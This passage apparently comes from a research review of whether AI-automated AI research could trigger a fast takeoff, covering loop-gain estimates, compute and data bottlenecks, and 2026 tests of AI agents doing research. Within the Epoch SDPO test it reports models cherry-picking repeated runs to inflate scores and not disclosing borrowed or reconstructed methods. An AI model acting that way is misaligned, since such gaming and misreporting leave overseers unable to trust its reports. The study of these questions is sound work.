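The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The tripling comes from a 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the early training of small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a modern model. If research effort triples each year in every case, the 1.5-fold estimate gives an r of 0.37 and a loop gain of about 0.2. The tenfold estimate gives an r of 2.1 and a loop gain of about 1.2, which would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. That loop gain is probably too high, because research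 effort seems to have grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort means a smaller r, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much smaller.

The value of c rests on the assumption that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that new algorithms had helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, better algorithms will raise capability by less than expected when compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found such algorithms because they were training ever larger models. Researchers who had to work with fixed compute might look for different kinds of algorithms.

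The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may have risen over time. If the first eight points added nothing, because early coding tools didn't help, and the last eight produced the whole fourfold uplift, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But they also think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from engineers' reports about their own work.

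### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its current gain is between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam uses their model, so the difference must come from the inputs.

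The most likely place for an error is the step from labour uplift to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the engineers' fourfold uplift straight into the formula, but note that research output usually rises by less because research also needs other inputs. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies that effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Each ECI point then adds 2.9% to research effort, and the loop gain is 0.19, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger to reach a gain of 1. If the true uplift is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, it would have to be about eleven times stronger. This correction alone is enough to produce Naam's range.

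Some correction of this kind is clearly right, so 0.6 is better seen as a high estimate for the past two years than a middle one. The size of the correction is less certain, because salaries may now be a smaller share of costs, and better AI may also choose better experiments, which would make the chips more productive as well as the people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's use of AI agents with its labour costs, and figures like this could narrow the range.

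Naam's loop gain of 0.2 would also raise the pace of progress by only 25%. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The bottom of that interval is close to what Naam's figure implies, but the central estimate is well above it. Naam acknowledges the chance of being wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

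### Would AI researchers have the same returns as human ones?

All estimates of r come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Returns could be lower when AI does the research, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research. More similar ideas would lower λ in Jones's equation, and r would fall in proportion. If λ were 0.6 for people and 0.3 for AI, an r of 1.5 would become 0.75.

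METR found something like this in a small experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If this is typical, a company could run a million AI researchers and get little more from them than from a thousand. However, the experiment covered only one optimisation problem, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer.

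AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute a model uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which the loop gain is above 1 for a while and then drops as the easier part has little left to improve.

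Other differences would make the returns higher for AI. Improving its AI can give a company better researchers as well as more of them, whereas hiring people adds researchers of about the same ability. Models based on efficiency include only the increase in numbers, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats them as something of a lower bound. We can't learn how much the gain in ability is worth from the history of human research teams.

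Some of these estimates may also overstate how much researchers contributed. The supply of chips grew rapidly as staff numbers rose, so part of the progress may have come from having more computing power for experiments. An r of 1.9 with growing compute might be well below 1 if compute stayed fixed.

### Which values would count strongly against a takeoff?

A loop gain of 0.6 today is weak evidence against a software-only takeoff, even if the figure is accurate. AI still did only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work on its own in August 2026, and most people who expect a takeoff would not expect the gain to pass 1 until AI did much more. Suppose someone thinks a takeoff has a 40% chance of happening, and that the chance of a gain below 1 at this stage is 80% if a takeoff is coming and 90% if it isn't. Seeing a gain below 1 should lower their estimate only to 37%.

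A loop gain that stayed at 0.6 while AI took over nearly all of the research would be much harder to reconcile with a coming takeoff. Suppose the same person gives this result a probability of 0.05 if a takeoff is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. Their estimate of the chance of a takeoff should then fall from 40% to about 6%. The trend in the loop gain is therefore much stronger evidence than any single value, and researchers should measure it against AI's share of the research as well as over time.

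Efficiency growth, the rate at which the cost of running an AI of given ability falls, is the other measurement to watch. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, where that cost fell by less than about half in a year while research staff more than doubled. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth, where efficiency grew more than about 3.6-fold a year.

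One slow year would be weak evidence, because discoveries arrive irregularly and research effort only slightly more than doubles in a year at the current rate of hiring. A better test would run until effort had grown tenfold, which would take about two years and eight months at that rate. If efficiency had grown less than fivefold by then, r would be below 0.7. That would be strong evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, provided that research by AIs had no higher returns than research by humans.

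Once AI does nearly all the work, that proviso no longer applies, and the test could be much shorter because a company can multiply its AI researchers tenfold in months. If efficiency only about tripled across a tenfold increase in AI research effort, r would be about 0.5, and both (b) and (c) would be very unlikely for that kind of AI. An r of 0.8 would be strong evidence against (b), but (c) would still be possible, because a large enough initial push could still bring several years of progress in the first twelve months.

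## How would shortages of chips, time or data show themselves?

Researchers need chips to run experiments, time for the experiments to finish, and data to train the next model. If any of these ran short, a company could add a million AI researchers and see little extra progress. Each shortage would produce different evidence, so anyone who expects one of them to prevent a fast takeoff can say in advance what to look for.

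### Can researchers replace chips?

Suppose every experiment takes one researcher and 100 chips, and a company has ten researchers and 1,000 chips. Hiring more researchers achieves nothing, because there are no chips for them to use. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. Suppose instead that two researchers can plan an experiment so well together that it needs only 50 chips. With 40 researchers, the company could run 20 experiments on the same 1,000 chips instead of 10. Researchers have partly replaced chips, so the two are to some extent substitutes.

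A standard formula covers both cases. It makes the pace of research

(½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, whereas Tadepalli's σ concerned different research tasks. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes and those with a σ below 1 are complements. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if labour grows and the stock of chips stays the same.

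| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits the pace of research, however many AI researchers the company runs. But this limit is hard to detect at first. Doubling the labour raises the pace by 33% to 46% in every row of the table, and nobody measures research precisely enough to tell those figures apart. Even after a tenfold increase in labour, a σ of 0.83 gives much the same pace as a σ of 1.

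In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought guesses that σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and compute, is between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. In that case, a takeoff could get well under way before chips held it back. Some sceptics instead use a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. But economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold and workers do not become smarter, so the manufacturing figure may not apply to AI research.

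### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies that can easily substitute computing for researchers should have started using far more computing per researcher. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used this idea to estimate how easily OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek could make that substitution between 2014 and 2024. Its model measures this with σ, the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

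They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing and research labor are perfect complements.

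The choice between these versions matters because, with σ below 1, a software-only takeoff could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither result is firm. The researchers had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research computing. A press report put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Another way of calculating chip prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. (With the table's equal weights, even 0.89 would put the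 ceiling at about 300 times today's pace.) Opposite answers from such thin data should barely change anyone's view of a takeoff. Because estimates of r are similarly wide, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for trials instead of more historical data.

Forethought has a better argument against the second version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years. If progress depended on these experiments, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly, and they apparently did not. But rising chip purchases may have produced some of the measured improvement, which would weaken the argument.

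### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

An earlier study found that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient on their own. All the improvements they tested, together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to less than 100 times.

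Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers were 7.9 times more efficient in their use of computing at a low level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. If the trend continues to 2023 computing budgets, the advantage would be 352 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, plus a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data, accounts for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

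So some of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may have been two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. The choice of baseline can hide this. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

A slowdown in algorithmic progress once training runs stop growing could matter more for a software-only takeoff than anything in the spending data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a case where algorithms then improve only half as fast. That would halve r, putting every central estimate in the previous section below 1. Forethought generally expects bottlenecks to be overcome, but it accepts that this one could very plausibly block a software-only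 takeoff.

The evidence for this effect is limited. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length. Researchers could look for the same effect today by measuring the gains from new algorithms both at a fixed, modest size and at the frontier. If chips are behind the progress, the gains should be much smaller at the fixed size.

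### What a shortage of chips would look like

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would suggest AI research needs little computing power. For most of them, their absence would be evidence against this. By conservation of expected evidence, however, that evidence is strong only if people had good reason to expect the observation.

According to the post, it would be strong evidence for a takeoff if universities with a few chips, or Chinese companies under effective export restrictions, kept making large contributions to algorithms. If they stopped, that would suggest that good ideas now require large experiments. But they might also stop because leading companies had hired the academics, or had stopped publishing and left outsiders to spend their time rediscovering secrets. A company with few chips will also have weaker models because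 it cannot train large ones, so it should be judged on how efficient its algorithms are. Anthropic, according to the post, has used talent to make up for having less computing power. If the ranking of companies came to match their stocks of chips, that would be moderate evidence of a bottleneck.

If small experiments failed to predict the results of large ones, that would be stronger evidence, because it tests the mechanism directly. Researchers often test an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, on a small model first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of one common optimiser over another stayed about the same across the sizes they tried, which suggests that some findings transfer. But they also say that some algorithms might look worse in small models and better in large ones, and a company short of chips would never find these. A company could record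 the gain each small experiment predicts and compare it with the gain in the final training run. If the predictions got worse as models grew, experiments would have to grow too. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do.

The third sign would be a slowdown in progress when the supply of chips stops growing quickly. According to the post, continued acceleration at that point would be strong evidence for a takeoff. If algorithmic efficiency improved more slowly even though AI labour kept growing, that would be strong evidence against one. Slower growth in capability would not be enough, since smaller training runs reduce capability directly. If mathematical theory turned out to be of little use to AI research, that would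 be at most weak evidence against a takeoff, because companies have other ways to reduce the computing they need.

A shortage might show up sooner in a company's own records. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between chips used to run AI researchers, to run experiments and to train models. If experiments were the bottleneck, a sensible company would leave some of its AI researchers idle and use their chips for experiments.

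### Growth with a minimum cycle time

Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but many experiments consist of steps that have to follow one another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the most extreme kind of takeoff, in which capability heads towards infinity at a particular date, requires the time between AI generations to shrink quickly towards zero.

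If every round takes a year, only five rounds fit into five years, and their total gain is finite even if each gain is far larger than the last. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability can exceed any level even if every round adds the same small amount. This doesn't happen if the rounds shorten too slowly. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with 12 divided by the round's number each time, ten rounds take 35 months, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90, and the total time grows without limit.

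Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method for the main training run takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

Any minimum time per round of improvement rules out a literal singularity, but whether a fast takeoff is possible depends on how long that minimum is. Suppose each round doubles capability, and the time per round halves from 12 months until it reaches a one-month minimum. The first four rounds take 22.5 months. After that, capability doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year. If the minimum is six months instead, capability only quadruples each year, hardly faster than the threefold yearly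 gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues used. A fast takeoff would then require each round to much more than double capability.

The sign to look for is a generation time that falls for a while and then levels off, even though the company keeps adding AI researchers and chips. Growth rates are a poor substitute, because capability growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might look like the approach to a singularity, yet growth like that can continue indefinitely without reaching one. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, but he warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a singularity, because that depends on the whole course of the process. Evidence of a minimum generation time counts heavily against infinite growth but may hardly affect claim (c), years of progress in months, because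 a tenfold speed-up would be enough for that.

### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the difficulty of organising research will prevent a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks losses at each step will make the trend look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

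One source of loss is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas top researchers have to make many improvements work together. Automatic methods for designing models caused great excitement during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but they never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than those methods did, but not to replace the top researchers soon.

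Lambert also argues that extra agents soon stop helping. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, which implies that if a tenth of the work has to go through one person, helpers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Like Narayanan, he expects similar models to propose similar solutions. He also expects people to keep competing over computing budgets and not to hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI, although he considers this a smaller obstacle.

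The best reply is that most of these losses occur because people still direct the AI. A system that could do a skilled researcher's whole job could also balance competing goals and think of the 300 tasks. Companies would have a strong reason to give it chips, since every doubling of software efficiency would halve the cost of running a model of given ability. So Lambert's argument is mainly a reason to expect full automation to come later, and is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

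His point about extra agents still holds under full automation, however. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. At any time there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use, and raising that limit also takes research. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce grows, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, or AI progress settles at a higher but steady rate. Trammell also suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than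 human ones.

If reliance on human direction is slowing progress, agents' proposals should pile up awaiting decisions, and progress should speed up once AI makes those decisions. If coordination between agents is slowing progress, letting AI decide should end the wait, but extra agents should still add little.

### When the human examples run out

Forethought describes three kinds of data shortage. There may be too little data, the data may not be good enough, or it may leave out some skill altogether. For AI research, poor quality and missing skills seem the more serious problems. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples on its own. AI also learned today's research methods from millions of explanations and programs written by people, and no such material would exist for a method that AI had just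 invented.

The second problem should be easy to detect. AI would do well on research that uses familiar methods and much worse on equally difficult research that uses new ones. Giving it a written summary of a new method would help only a little, because today's models need many varied examples to learn one.

Data may also have contributed more to past progress than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text, and found in a small-scale test that most of the gain came from the text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Some of this gain came from selecting the best of what people had already written, which companies can't keep repeating. An r estimated from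 those years would then be too high for a period in which AI has to write its own training material.

Forethought still expects data shortages to slow a takeoff without stopping it, because it thinks they make every step harder by about the same amount. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and the whole series takes 19 months. If every step took 1.5 times as long, the series would take 28 months. But if that multiplier grew by more than about a third with each step, the steps would stop getting shorter and the acceleration would end. Sceptics would therefore need to show that good data becomes harder to make at each new level of ability, not just that it is hard to make.

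### Limits that last

A company that hits one of these limits may never have had a reason to get round it before. σ tends to be higher over long periods, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies can't use a suddenly plentiful input well at first, but later invent methods that can. Forethought thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to test the new methods in experiments that take months.

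Good text from the internet was running short in 2025, and Forethought thinks that progress was slower than it would have been with more of it. But the overall pace held up, because companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Anyone who had predicted a lasting slowdown from the shortage would have been wrong.

To tell whether a limit is temporary or lasting, a company first has to find out which input is scarce by adding more of one at a time. In 2026 METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. If extra chips restored the pace and extra researchers did not, chips would be the scarce input. The company could then track how much computing each improvement required. If that amount kept falling, research would be finding ways around the shortage. If it stayed level or rose for several rounds, despite a large AI workforce trying to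 reduce it, the limit would probably last.

A single stall in progress is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because stalls may be normal. According to *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, each new generation of models quickly makes the improvements it can, then gets stuck until a stronger model or better supporting software arrives. Any of these stalls could be mistaken for a bottleneck, so it is more useful to compare generations. If chips and staff stay level and each new model still brings as large a gain as the last, in less time, the stalls do not prevent a takeoff. If the gains shrink and the stalls get longer over three or four generations, self-sustaining acceleration becomes much less likely.

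## What do tests of AI systems doing AI research show?

Most of the estimates so far come from research that people did. In 2026, several groups took a more direct approach, giving AI systems research problems and comparing the results with the work of human researchers. The AI systems beat experts at some problems and failed badly at others, so the task used in each test matters a great deal.

### Choosing experiments

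In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight machine learning problems, such as choosing the training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen a solution. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, so a model gained nothing from being a better programmer. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing.

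For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, without help from AI in designing experiments, and only the best attempt counted. The study compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. On the seven problems it did not refuse, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123.

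The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final solutions, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

Efficiency can rise much faster than quality because the last improvements to a solution take so much computing. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 11% higher at every point reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient, although its solutions are only slightly better.

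The saving still helps a company that is short of chips, because doubling the efficiency of its experiments has much the same effect as doubling its computing power for them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model of AI takeoff, the probability that better research taste alone would produce a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. The slower trend in final quality is a good reason for caution, since a takeoff requires results well beyond what experts achieve, as well as more efficient ways of matching them.

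Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to judge the originality of 540 of the models' solutions. None contained a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. They tuned or combined known methods in 92% of their solutions and modified a known method in the other 8%. The models' lack of invention is therefore not clear evidence of a serious weakness. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, or the problems may not have needed one.

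Prime Intellect gave AI agents more time on the NanoGPT speed-training contest. The starting recipe takes 3,290 training steps and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. It made half of that improvement on the first day. Again, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. People have invented new methods while working on NanoGPT, including the optimiser Muon, which cut the training time by 21% in October 2024.

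### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did require something new. Epoch picked a recent human invention that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and asked the models to find a method that worked as well. SDPO improves reinforcement learning by letting a model learn from written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, as well as from its scores (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

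Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing method. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% with equal training time, because it made training much slower. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones, so chance variation made a useless method look useful. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also described their methods at length without admitting how much those methods drew on existing work.

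While Epoch was finishing the study, two newer models came out, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Its score therefore isn't evidence that newer models are better at inventing methods. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched SDPO, even with a good idea of the answer. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of one.

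This test covered a single problem, and Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked. Most human projects don't produce a method that good, and nobody knows how many research teams would have matched it on the same budget. Suppose AI could match such a method in one project out of ten. Two projects would still both fail 81% of the time, but a large company could easily afford to run ten. The company would then have to find the one real success among ten confident write-ups. If people have to do that checking, their time may limit the pace of research.

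### Answering an open question

Unlike Sol and Fable 5, the AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had no score to improve. The study used two papers that research teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives unexpected data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for chips. Members of the teams behind the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

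The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One wrote that the experiments were "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own.

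The agents lacked the judgement to pursue those hypotheses properly. They tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were bad. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The two agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have considered starting again.

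Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. These possible biases probably did not change the verdict, since the AI reviews contained many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

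### Why the results differ

| Test | Did the AI have a score to improve? | Human comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Yes | Best of at least two experts with the same computing | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Prime Intellect | Yes | Record from a long-running public contest | 82% of the gap closed |
| Owen and Bye | Yes | A successful published method | 15% of the gain |
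| Kirgis and colleagues | No | A conference paper that took months | Both papers rejected |

Having a score helps an AI because it can try many things and keep whatever works. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method in four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0 went from 1.12 times as efficient as the expert to 0.54 times. With only four problems, this drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the AI, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that an AI is considerably worse without a score, but not useless.

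The lack of a score can't explain Epoch's result, however, because Sol and Fable 5 had one. The better explanation is that known methods were not enough for Epoch's task. On TasteVal, a model could beat the expert by combining published techniques well. Epoch's models started from a strong method that already used many such techniques, and they had to match an idea that had moved the field forward.

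How much these failures matter for a takeoff depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended work and how much comes from improving a measurable score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how the work at leading companies divides between the two. If nearly all of it is improving a measurable score, today's AI could already do a large part of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations accounted for most of the algorithmic gains they could reconstruct, which suggests that rare ideas matter too. The British government's AI Security Institute describes a similar division of labour inside the companies in its *Technical primer* (November 2026). AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

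### Feeling faster and being faster

An AI that can't do research alone may still make researchers faster, which is all that claim (a) requires. The best-known test of this is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

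This was direct evidence against claim (a) for those programmers and the AI tools of early 2025, but it is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% (interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the newcomers, the estimated cut was 4% (interval: a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

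METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because AI had become too popular for the trial to work properly. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for only four of them. AI saves 20% overall, but if the programmer holds back three of those four tasks, the measured saving is only 7%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an AI agent was busy also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

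In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and comparing two AI models rather than work with and without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot covered only one task, with a clear number to improve. Like TasteVal's efficiency figure, the 1.8 measures the time needed to reach a given result, not how much better the final programs were.

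### How far to trust self-reports

The programmers in the first trial believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but their time had actually risen to 119%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Estimates of the loop gain also depend on what engineers say about their own work. If Anthropic's engineers overestimate by the same factor, their fourfold labour uplift is about 2.7-fold, and the loop gain of 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from it drops to about 0.4. Nobody has measured the error at Anthropic, though, and it could be larger or smaller with today's tools.

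Similar doubts came up a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 among its staff gave a median estimate of twofold for their own uplift. In a thread that wunan copied to LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk said he suspected that such figures were inflated, but pointed out that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

Accurate reports of speed-ups can also overstate how much value AI adds. Someone might use AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, but they would never have spent ten hours on it. The speed-up is tenfold, but the chart may be worth no more than an ordinary hour's work. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI at work.

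Counting output can overstate the uplift from AI, because AI can write more code than a job needs. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift of more than twofold for individual researchers, a much weaker conclusion than eightfold. A randomised trial inside an AI company would be more convincing than any of these figures, but it would probably face the same refusals as METR's follow-up.

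### What a failed test proves

A failed test counts most directly against claims about the AI that took it. Anyone who thought in the summer of 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 could take over whole research projects had good reason to drop the idea after Kirgis and colleagues' results. But an AI that fails such tests can still be useful for research, as Claude's share of the work at Anthropic shows.

These failures are little evidence against the claim that full automation would bring a fast takeoff, because the models had not reached full automation. Even if later models reached it and no takeoff followed, a proponent could argue that the threshold for takeoff is higher.

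Results like these also go out of date quickly. On TasteVal, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, needed about 14 times as much computing as the expert to reach the same score, while Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert. Judging from o1 alone that AI was bad at choosing experiments would have been wrong within two years.

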